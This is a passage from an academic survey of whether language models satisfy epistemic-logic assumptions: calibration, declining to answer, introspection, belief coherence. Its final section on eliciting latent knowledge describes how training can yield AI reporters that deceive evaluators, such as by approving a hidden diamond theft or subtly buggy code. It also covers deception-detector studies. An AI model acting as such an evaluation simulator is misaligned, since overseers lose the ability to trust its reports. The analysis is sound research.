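Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, studied models that generate text by filling in blanks in any order. These models suffer less from the reversal curse. In a one-layer version, the contribution of the word B to the score of a missing word A is

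α · Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is the stored evidence that B provides for A, and it does not depend on word order. The attention weight α, which depends on the words' positions, determines how much of this evidence the model uses. Training the model to fill the blank in "__ is B" increases Y(A, B), which also helps it complete "B is __". This agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model must have been trained to predict A from B. What it learns from predicting B from A is stored separately.

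### What written reasoning restores

When a model writes "Russ is married to Hay" before answering, "Hay" becomes part of its input. The lower layers can then look up her birthplace as they would for a simple question. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this is why chain of thought helps, since the representation a model forms when "Hay" is its answer may not be suitable for looking up facts about her.

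Chain of thought restores closure only if the model can perform each step. If it can't recall Alice when given Bob, writing "First I need to find Bob's wife" doesn't help. It could instead list women it knows of, recall each one's husband and stop when it reaches Bob. As with the factors of 8,633, checking a candidate is easier than finding one.

Let K_b(E) be the event that the model can establish E within a computation budget b, such as one forward pass or a thousand written tokens. For many pairs of facts E and F that together imply G, K_b(E) and K_b(F) hold when b is one forward pass, but K_b(G) does not. K_b(G) often holds with a larger budget. Gemini 3 Pro's improvement with filler shows that the budget matters even when the model writes nothing before its answer. The network's design also matters, since a looped network can do more in one pass with the same stored weights.

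The right limit depends on the question. A long limit suits asking what a model could discover in a day's work, while a short one suits asking what it can work out without leaving a readable record, which is why Balesni and colleagues were interested in two-hop questions.

### Are these failures of retrieval?

A defender of the partition model could reply that the language model knows these things but fails to retrieve them. When a person forgets a name and remembers it an hour later, we don't usually say that they didn't know it in between.

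This describes well what happens to the second fact in a two-hop question. The model's answer to the simple question shows that it knows where Hay was born, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure does not come from missing knowledge. But the description fits poorly for the conclusion that follows from the two facts. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the models had never read where Russ's spouse was born, and the correct city was no more probable than any other. They had no stored answer to retrieve, so they had to work it out, a step the closure assumption takes for granted.

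The reply is more plausible for the reversal curse, because the reversed sentence describes an event the model already knows. The weights do contain the information, since anyone could find Bob's wife by asking the model for the husband of every woman it has read about. But that search takes many forward passes, and in Ma and colleagues' one-layer network, a direct question about Bob leaves all the candidates tied.

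If a search of any length counts as retrieval, then a model also knows the prime factors of every number in its prompt, because it could find them by trial division. To avoid this result, the defender too needs a budget that limits how long retrieval may take.

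## Do language models know what they know and what they do not?

In a partition model, an agent always knows whether she knows the answer to a question. The two introspection properties behind this suggest tests for a language model. It should be confident when it can give the right answer (positive introspection) and decline or express doubt when it can't (negative introspection).

The usual starting point is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. They found that models can often tell when they know a fact, but not always, as Gondil (2026) summarises in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*

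### Confidence and success

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. But a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, as when it gets 60% of questions right and always reports 60% confidence.

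In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. They switched reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve the task in hidden text before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

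In a second experiment, the models could turn tasks down. Each model was offered nine tasks in a row, earning $1 for every accepted task it solved and losing $1 for every one it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every task would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

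The models could see how their earlier attempts had turned out, yet their average estimates stayed above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers. It got no better at telling which tasks it could solve, but its profits rose because it became more cautious. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. All the models came close to maximizing expected utility given their own estimates. In this respect they resemble Geanakoplos's agents, who choose well given a mistaken view of their situation.

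Working on a task didn't reliably improve the estimates either. In a third experiment, ten models worked through multi-step software problems and gave a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The newest models in these experiments were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so later models may do better.

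### Declining to answer

The benchmark AA-Omniscience tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. In one, the model must give the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, 28.0 counts as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as declining. The models can't use a search engine or other tools, and they are told to answer only if they are confident.

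If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers, the two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly. It therefore comes close to a test of negative introspection.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best score was 4.8. GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Scores have since risen sharply, even though the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Fable 5.1 has the highest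 accuracy, 68%. None of these models is among the latest. By 18 November, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon held the top three places on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but Carbon scored higher because it gave far fewer wrong ones.

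A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model knows the limits of its knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declines a question it could have answered fails at positive introspection, and the hallucination rate does not detect this. To find such failures, a tester would have to make the model guess at the questions it declined and count the correct answers.

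### Wrong answers and guesses

A high hallucination rate does not prove a failure of negative introspection. A model might give a wrong answer because it believes the answer, in which case it doesn't know that it lacks the right one. But it might also recognize that it doesn't know the answer and guess anyway.

Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability p of being right. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or none. Guessing then earns p points on average, so it always pays. Under AA-Omniscience's net score, where a wrong answer costs a point, guessing earns

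p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above 1/2, so even a model with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty would give some wrong answers when maximizing its expected score. Given ten questions at 60% confidence, it would score best by answering them all, getting about six right and four wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it would decline none of the questions it missed. Fable 5.1 gave about three correct answers for every wrong one, so its high rate could reflect a tendency to answer despite uncertainty.

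Training may encourage such gambles. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Adam Kalai and others, who trace hallucination partly to benchmarks that reward guessing over declining to answer. According to this account, developers reinforce overconfident answers when they train models to do well on these benchmarks.

### Signals of ignorance inside the model

If a model represents its own ignorance before it guesses, a signal of this should be detectable in its activations. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, some asked about a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which was missing.

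Just before writing the first token of its response, a model scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "unsure", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive difference, or *margin*, predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

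When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models generally answered these.

Nguyen and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to infer that the activations carry information about whether a question is answerable. This inference alone would show little, because even an untrained network's activations usually determine the whole prompt. The model also computes the margin itself, which matters more because it means the model can use at least some of this information.

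To find out which parts of the model produce the margin, they attached an adjustable gate to each component that contributes to it. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then added pressure to open or close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure make up the *commit-abstain circuit*, typically about 5% of the total. Within the circuit, components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour declining, which often can't overturn the lead that answering has already built up.

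Strengthening the components that favour declining only partly helps. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified them up to threefold, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). A small classifier that used the contribution of each of the circuit's components separately worked better, cutting the share of answerable questions declined from 32% to 13%. It was right about whether to answer or decline 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models were by the sign of the margin.

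So the separate contributions contain information that is lost when the model adds them up. But the classifier, like any probe, may extract information that the model itself cannot use. The study also did not examine wrong answers to questions with known answers, the kind of error that AA-Omniscience counts.

A model may also have a signal for whether it recognises the person or thing it is asked about. Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied such signals in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), and Nguyen and colleagues note that hallucinations can result when circuits for recognising entities misfire. Recognising a name is different from recalling a particular fact about the person or thing it refers to. A model could recognise a minor politician's name but have retained nothing about her birthplace, and it would guess if recognising the name were enough to stop it from declining to answer.

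### Invented concepts

All these tests use questions about things the model might know. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) instead use questions about things that don't exist, which makes theirs the nearest existing test of unawareness. They created 62,411 concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

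Jung and Gonen sometimes ask directly whether the concept exists. In other questions, they treat it as real and ask what it means, or when or where it originated. The table shows how often several models failed to decline when asked about a sample of invented terms. Like AA-Omniscience, Jung and Gonen call this the hallucination rate, but they calculate it as a share of all responses, so the two rates aren't comparable.

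| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Some models did well partly because they declined more questions in general, including those about common, real concepts. Jung and Gonen found that a model's rate of declining questions about invented concepts correlated strongly with its rate for rare real ones (0.78) but only weakly with its rate for common ones (0.31). So the test may also indicate how models handle real but obscure topics.

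A model answering a question about "entermolecule chemistry" can't be unaware of the term, but it may have overlooked the possibility that no such thing exists. Gemini 3.6 Flash can usually recognise that such a term is invented when asked whether it is real, but often explains it when the question doesn't mention that possibility. This resembles Li's version of Watson, who realises that there was no intruder as soon as someone asks him. But the model could also have registered that the term might not be real and answered anyway, as in the commit-abstain study. Measuring the model's internal signals while it explains an invented term could help distinguish these cases.

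A test that separates unawareness from uncertainty would first have to avoid mentioning the possibility being tested. Suppose a model drafts the contract for Hart's house and driveway. If it is unsure about the city's regulations, it can flag them in the draft, but if it is unaware of them, it will write a draft that doesn't allow for them.

The tester then mentions that such regulations might exist, without saying what they require. A model that was unaware of the possibility now has a reason to revise the contract, while one that had already considered and dismissed it does not. This second step is needed because a model might leave the regulations out of its draft after judging them unimportant. Even so, the test would show only that the model had not been attending to a possibility it could conceive of. Testing for a missing concept would require one that was absent from the training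 data, such as a disease discovered after the data was collected.

### Noticing changes in internal state

Introspection in a partition model requires the agent to distinguish her own internal state from other states. Williamson disputes the assumption that people can do this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this ability in Claude models by changing their activations and asking whether they noticed.

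1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust.
2. A new prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought into the model's activations, and asked whether it detected one.
3. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern for dust to the activations at one layer while the model responded.

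A trial counted as a success only if the response was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model could not infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection. When nothing was injected, none of the publicly released models reported an injection in any of 100 trials. Injecting the patterns did not increase Opus 4.1's "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make it more inclined to say yes. On one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean was calm.

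A model that detects so few injections should be less sure when it denies one. Suppose half of all trials include an injection, and the model notices one in five and never gives a false alarm. If it notices nothing, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. If the model then flatly denies an injection, it is treating the absence of a signal as much stronger evidence than it is, while the ozone agent makes the opposite mistake of treating it as no evidence.

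Opus 4.1 also did worse without the explanation about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's previous answer. When asked about it, Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. Altering those activations can therefore give the model a false belief about its intentions.

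Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, that its mechanism is unknown and that injection puts models in an unnatural situation. The models may also have made up other details they reported, such as how an injected thought felt. Noticing an injected concept is different from knowing which facts one knows, so success on this test would not establish either introspection property for factual knowledge.

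Models can often predict their own behaviour, but this does not necessarily require introspection. Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse a request, and then gave them the same request in a new conversation. Across 300 requests, each in three wordings, their predictions were right between 80% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 96% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the time. For requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, accuracy was only 56–79%. GPT-5.2 reported maximum confidence for 80% of its wrong predictions.

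Any observer could predict that a model will refuse an obviously harmful request. A test can therefore show that a model has special access to its own dispositions only if the model predicts its own refusals better than another model can from the same request.

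## Does a language model have one set of beliefs to describe?

In a partition model, the agent has exactly one possibility set in each state. Her answer to a question about an event depends on that set, not on the wording of the question or the reason for asking. A language model's answers may depend on both, and on the role its prompt assigns it. For example, a model might give "the claim is supported" a probability of 0.7 and, in a separate conversation, give "the claim is not supported" a probability of 0.6. No single assignment of probabilities to states produces both numbers.

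### Four standards for an internal state

One approach is to look for beliefs in a model's activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four standards.

| Standard | Requirement | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its contents are mostly true on matters where the model should have true beliefs | On any usable test set, "true" coincides with properties such as "true and easy to check online" |
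| Coherence | Its contents are roughly consistent, obey the laws of probability and survive rewording | Whatever is true in some other possible world is coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers | A representation of a sentence's language could be just as uniform |
| Use | The model relies on it, as a believer would, to choose its output | Models use many representations, and nobody understands the whole process well enough to pick out the role of belief |

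Relying on accuracy alone has misled researchers. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%. A coherence-based method from Collin Burns and colleagues also failed on negated sentences. There is also some evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern for truth can differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

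The partition model requires perfect coherence because it represents two descriptions of the same event as the same set. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a language model be coherent enough to treat it as viewing the world in roughly one way. Hardly anything would pass an exact test of coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether probabilities derived from probes satisfied four inequalities to within a hundred-millionth. For every model and subject, at most 0.206% of statement pairs did.

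### Doubts about models as believers

A representation could carry accurate information without being a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything about it.

Hofweber and colleagues also question whether a model trained only on text has beliefs at all. Unlike something imagined, a belief is defective if it is false. Training on text adjusts a model's internal states only to predict the next token, so a state that misrepresents the world but predicts the text well isn't defective, and therefore isn't a belief. Hofweber and colleagues think further training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, truth becomes part of what its internal states are for. A chatbot could then have beliefs even if the model it was built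 from had none.

If a model has no beliefs, its contradictory answers are not irrational. Hofweber and colleagues call such a system *arational*, like a toaster, because the norms of consistent belief don't apply to it. A related view compares language models to libraries or printing presses, which only pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from human text. But they see a challenge to this view when models seem to refer to things in new ways.

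### Belief as what predicts behaviour

According to *interpretationism*, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman formulated it in 2025, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the assumption that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This leaves open what a belief is made of. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

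For an interpretationist, whether a model has one set of beliefs depends on whether one set predicts what it does across different prompts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this with nine models in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each area had 500 cases, each with one yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient had the disease. The models were given 16 prompts for each case, three asking how likely the answer was to be yes and 13 asking for a decision.

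They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For each kind of decision j, the probability of acting depends on z as follows:

log-odds of acting = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z)

The *log-odds* of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the model's probability reports and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

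For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The decisions also included equivalent problems in different words. A bet that gains r points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when

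p·r − (1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 1/(r + 1)

With r = 2, the threshold is 1/3. The threshold is also 1/3 when missing an ill patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or when the prompt specifies it directly. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept the bet than to act in the other two versions. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

These results support attributing a single degree of belief to a capable model on each question, at least when the prompt contains the relevant facts. They don't show that its beliefs about different questions are consistent with each other, or that it can explain its decisions.

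In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four smaller models, each with and without reasoning, to choose between two options and name the most important factor. The options might be two drugs that differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take them. From each model's earlier choices, they estimated how much weight it gave each factor. These weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices in new problems, but the models named the factor that contributed most to the predicted choice only 61.0% of the time.

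Some of the mismatches were close calls between two factors. But in 314 cases where the factor Freedman and Toni had inferred differed from the one the model had named, they removed each from the prompt in turn. Removing the inferred factor changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named factor. So the choices were systematic, but the models' explanations were only a partial guide to them.

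### Do stated probabilities fit together?

If a model's beliefs about different questions come from one set of possibilities, its probabilities should obey the laws of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* using *Dutch books*, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.5, and will pay those amounts for tickets that each pay 1 if the event happens. The two tickets cost her 1.10 and exactly one of them pays out, so she loses 0.10 whether or not A happens.

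Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain rating. They checked whether the answers followed three rules: the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most combinations of model and rule showed violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30.

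Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. But the improvement doesn't prove that one set of beliefs produced all the answers within a conversation, because a model that can see its earlier numbers can choose later ones to match.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, removed that possibility by asking every question in a separate call. Seven models had to judge, for example, whether a claim X was true, given reports from a source and the source's track record. Potash asked for the probability of X, the probability of each hidden possibility z (such as the source being careful or careless), and the probability of X given each z. These should satisfy the *law of total probability*:

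P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

Suppose a model gives the source a 0.6 chance of being careful, and gives X a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if the source is careless. Its direct answer for X should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from the figure its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9.

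So a model can be nearly coherent across separate conversations. Potash used newer models than Filbry and colleagues did and included the same evidence in every prompt, whereas forecasts about films and politics depend on what the model happens to recall. Either difference could explain Potash's better results.

Potash also reworded some questions to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6.5 percentage points near a probability of one half. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted under every wording, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them.

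The results also depend on how researchers measure the model's probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of these two possibilities should add up to 1. When the researchers used the next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no", the sum was off by 0.29 on average, and "no" was the more probable answer to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average error was 0.12. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a belief by next-token probabilities, which were less coherent than the written ones for this model.

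### Two sides of a conversation

Another test of consistency uses sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such a sentence can be true but that nobody can sensibly assert it. The partition model gives a reason. The sentence describes the event E ∩ ¬K(E), with K read as the speaker's knowledge, and by conjunction and truth,

K(E ∩ ¬K(E)) = K(E) ∩ K(¬K(E)) ⊆ K(E) ∩ ¬K(E) = ∅

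In the die example, "the number is not a six, but she doesn't know it" is true when the die lands on two or four, but she can never know that it is true.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on Moore's sentences. The models generally treated these sentences as odder than ordinary ones but less odd than contradictions. They accepted the sentences far more often when the speaker was only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet, and so wasn't vouching for it.

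Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what a speaker called Robin would say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Most models judged that in this situation she would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". Yet many of the same models considered the situation possible when told that she had said it. With reasoning switched on, the models in each family accepted as possible 27–58% of the situations they had ruled out when predicting what Robin would say.

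The test covers the models' judgments about Robin, not their own beliefs, and it left out the largest models. But the same facts about Robin should determine both answers, and for most of the models tested they did not.

### Can the prompt be part of the state?

A defender of the partition model can reply that the prompt is part of the state. Changing the prompt then changes the state, and an agent can believe different things in different states without contradicting itself.

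This reply can make almost any pattern of answers consistent. Let a state be a pair (w, x), where w is a way the world might be and x is all the text the model has received. Let B(x) be the set of worlds that fit the model's answer to x, and define

P(w, x) = {(w′, x) : w′ ∈ B(x)}

The possibility set is the same for every w, so positive and negative introspection both hold. If no single answer contradicts itself, the set is not empty, and the result is a KD45 model of belief.

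But this construction doesn't limit how B(x) changes with x. A model that calls a patient ill under one wording and healthy under another satisfies it as well as a consistent model does. The construction resembles Elga and Rayo's access table with a separate row for every prompt. It allows contradictions even within one conversation, because each answer adds to the text and so changes x for the next question.

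To make a claim that evidence could refute, one has to divide the prompt into evidence e, such as a patient's record, and a request q, such as a question or a decision to make. The model has one set of beliefs about the matter if

B(e, q) = B(e, q′) for all requests q and q′

For a language model to have one set of beliefs, those beliefs can change in response to new evidence but must not change just because the request does. Smolin and Wilder tested a version of this condition for degrees of belief by keeping the case fixed and varying the instruction. The strongest models they tested came close to meeting it.

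It is not always clear whether part of a prompt is evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make the model identify itself as Gemini. They think the prompt really changed its belief, partly because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When other prompts gave Gemini a fictional role, such as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity.

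Including the prompt in the state works well for the Qwen case. In the agent's case, B(x) would contain only worlds where the documents are secure, even though the prompt states that there was a breach and Gemini probably treated the scene as fiction.

The same initial prompt can also lead to different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The text x must therefore include the model's own reasoning, so the beliefs belong to one run of the model, not to its weights. Philosophers disagree about whether the believer is the run or the weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) adds two more candidates, which identify the believer partly by the persona the model adopts.

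Describing a model's beliefs relative to a prompt is enough for someone who will always use the model with that prompt. If a clinic sends every patient's record with the same instruction, it needs to know how accurate the answers to that instruction are. Whether another wording would produce different answers doesn't matter to the clinic. But if the model reasons before answering, the clinic should check how much its answers vary between runs.

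Describing a model's beliefs separately for each prompt is not enough for anyone who needs to apply a conclusion from one prompt to another. A program may ask a model for P(z) in one call and P(X | z) in the next, then multiply the two. The product is meaningful only if both answers reflect the same beliefs. Similarly, a tester may ask a model in an interview whether some software is safe, then have it install the software. Smith and colleagues warn against assuming that the model's belief in the first setting persists in the second. If the model's behaviour contradicts its interview answer, it may have lied, played a role or changed its mind, and treating each prompt as a separate state cannot distinguish these explanations.

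## What does this mean for getting a model to report what it knows?

If a model's answer in an interview conflicts with what it does later, a tester learns that something is wrong. Often, though, she has only the answer and no way to check it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report its latent knowledge, which is what it knows about matters that the people questioning it cannot check.

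"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a predictor, which takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would approve the plan.

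To predict this video correctly, the predictor must have taken the picture into account. It therefore seems to know about the tampering, although it outputs only a video. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases they can't follow.

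Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's representation of what is happening into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. When a picture hides the theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people make mistakes during training, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

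### Why correct feedback is not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this worry into theorems. It describes the world as a set of variables connected by cause and effect. An agent observes some of them and answers a question about another, Y. An evaluator, who may observe different variables, makes a best guess, E, at the value of Y. The agent earns 1 if its answer equals E and 0 otherwise. An answer is honest if it is the value of Y that the agent thinks most likely.

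A *distribution* specifies how likely the variables are to take each value, so a vault that attracts cleverer thieves has a different distribution. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them.

Suppose we want to know whether the diamond is in the vault. The agent sees the camera image and a weight sensor's reading, but the evaluator understands only the camera image.

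| Case | Camera | Weight sensor | Honest answer | Evaluator's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | Too light | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a picture | Diamond | Too light | No | Yes |

Theorem 5.1 applies if hidden thefts already occur in training. The evaluator then makes a *learnable mistake*, which means that for some observations o,

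most probable value of E given o ≠ most probable value of Y given o

The agent is rewarded for matching E, so its best policy is to answer "yes" after a hidden theft. Every robustly capable agent is therefore dishonest. The proof also needs the agent's beliefs to be accurate, and for this it relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which holds for almost all environments where answers affect nothing except the reward. Random errors by the evaluator do less harm. If the evaluator presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the truth is still the best prediction of E, so the agent still maximizes its reward by answering honestly.

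Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under another distribution. In the example, hidden thefts happen only after training.

1. Compare two goals, giving the most probable true answer and matching the evaluator's guess.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same policies are best for both goals there.
3. Take an agent that is best at matching the evaluator under every distribution. By step 2, it also gives the true answers throughout training.
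4. A training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may therefore produce this agent.
5. After a hidden theft, the agent answers "yes", although it considers "no" more probable.

Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*. In their more practical example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, a model trained on them may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, and so approve code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

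The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. It also assumes that training selects reporters only by their answers, so it may not apply to methods that take account of how a reporter reaches those answers. Christiano and colleagues consider several such methods. One favours simple reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and for a large enough predictor the human simulator is simpler. Another favours fast reporters, because a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They find this one more hopeful, though it works only if the training questions are hard enough that simulating a person takes more computation than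 translating.

Economists have ways of getting truthful reports from people. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to AI models, because an auction takes the bidders' goals as given and works only because the winner gets the object. A deployed model usually gets nothing for an honest answer, so its training has to shape its goals so that it answers honestly without a reward.

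### An ideal agent can still mislead

The agent in these theorems is close to the agent of a partition model. The values of the variables it observes sort the possible states into cells, and it updates its probabilities on the cell it is in. It also has the partition model's other strengths:

- It uses the same variables as the true description of the world, and the developers use them too. Nobody is unaware of anything relevant.
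- It is never wrong about what it observes, which is a form of nondelusion.
- It makes the best possible use of its model of the world, which amounts to logical omniscience.

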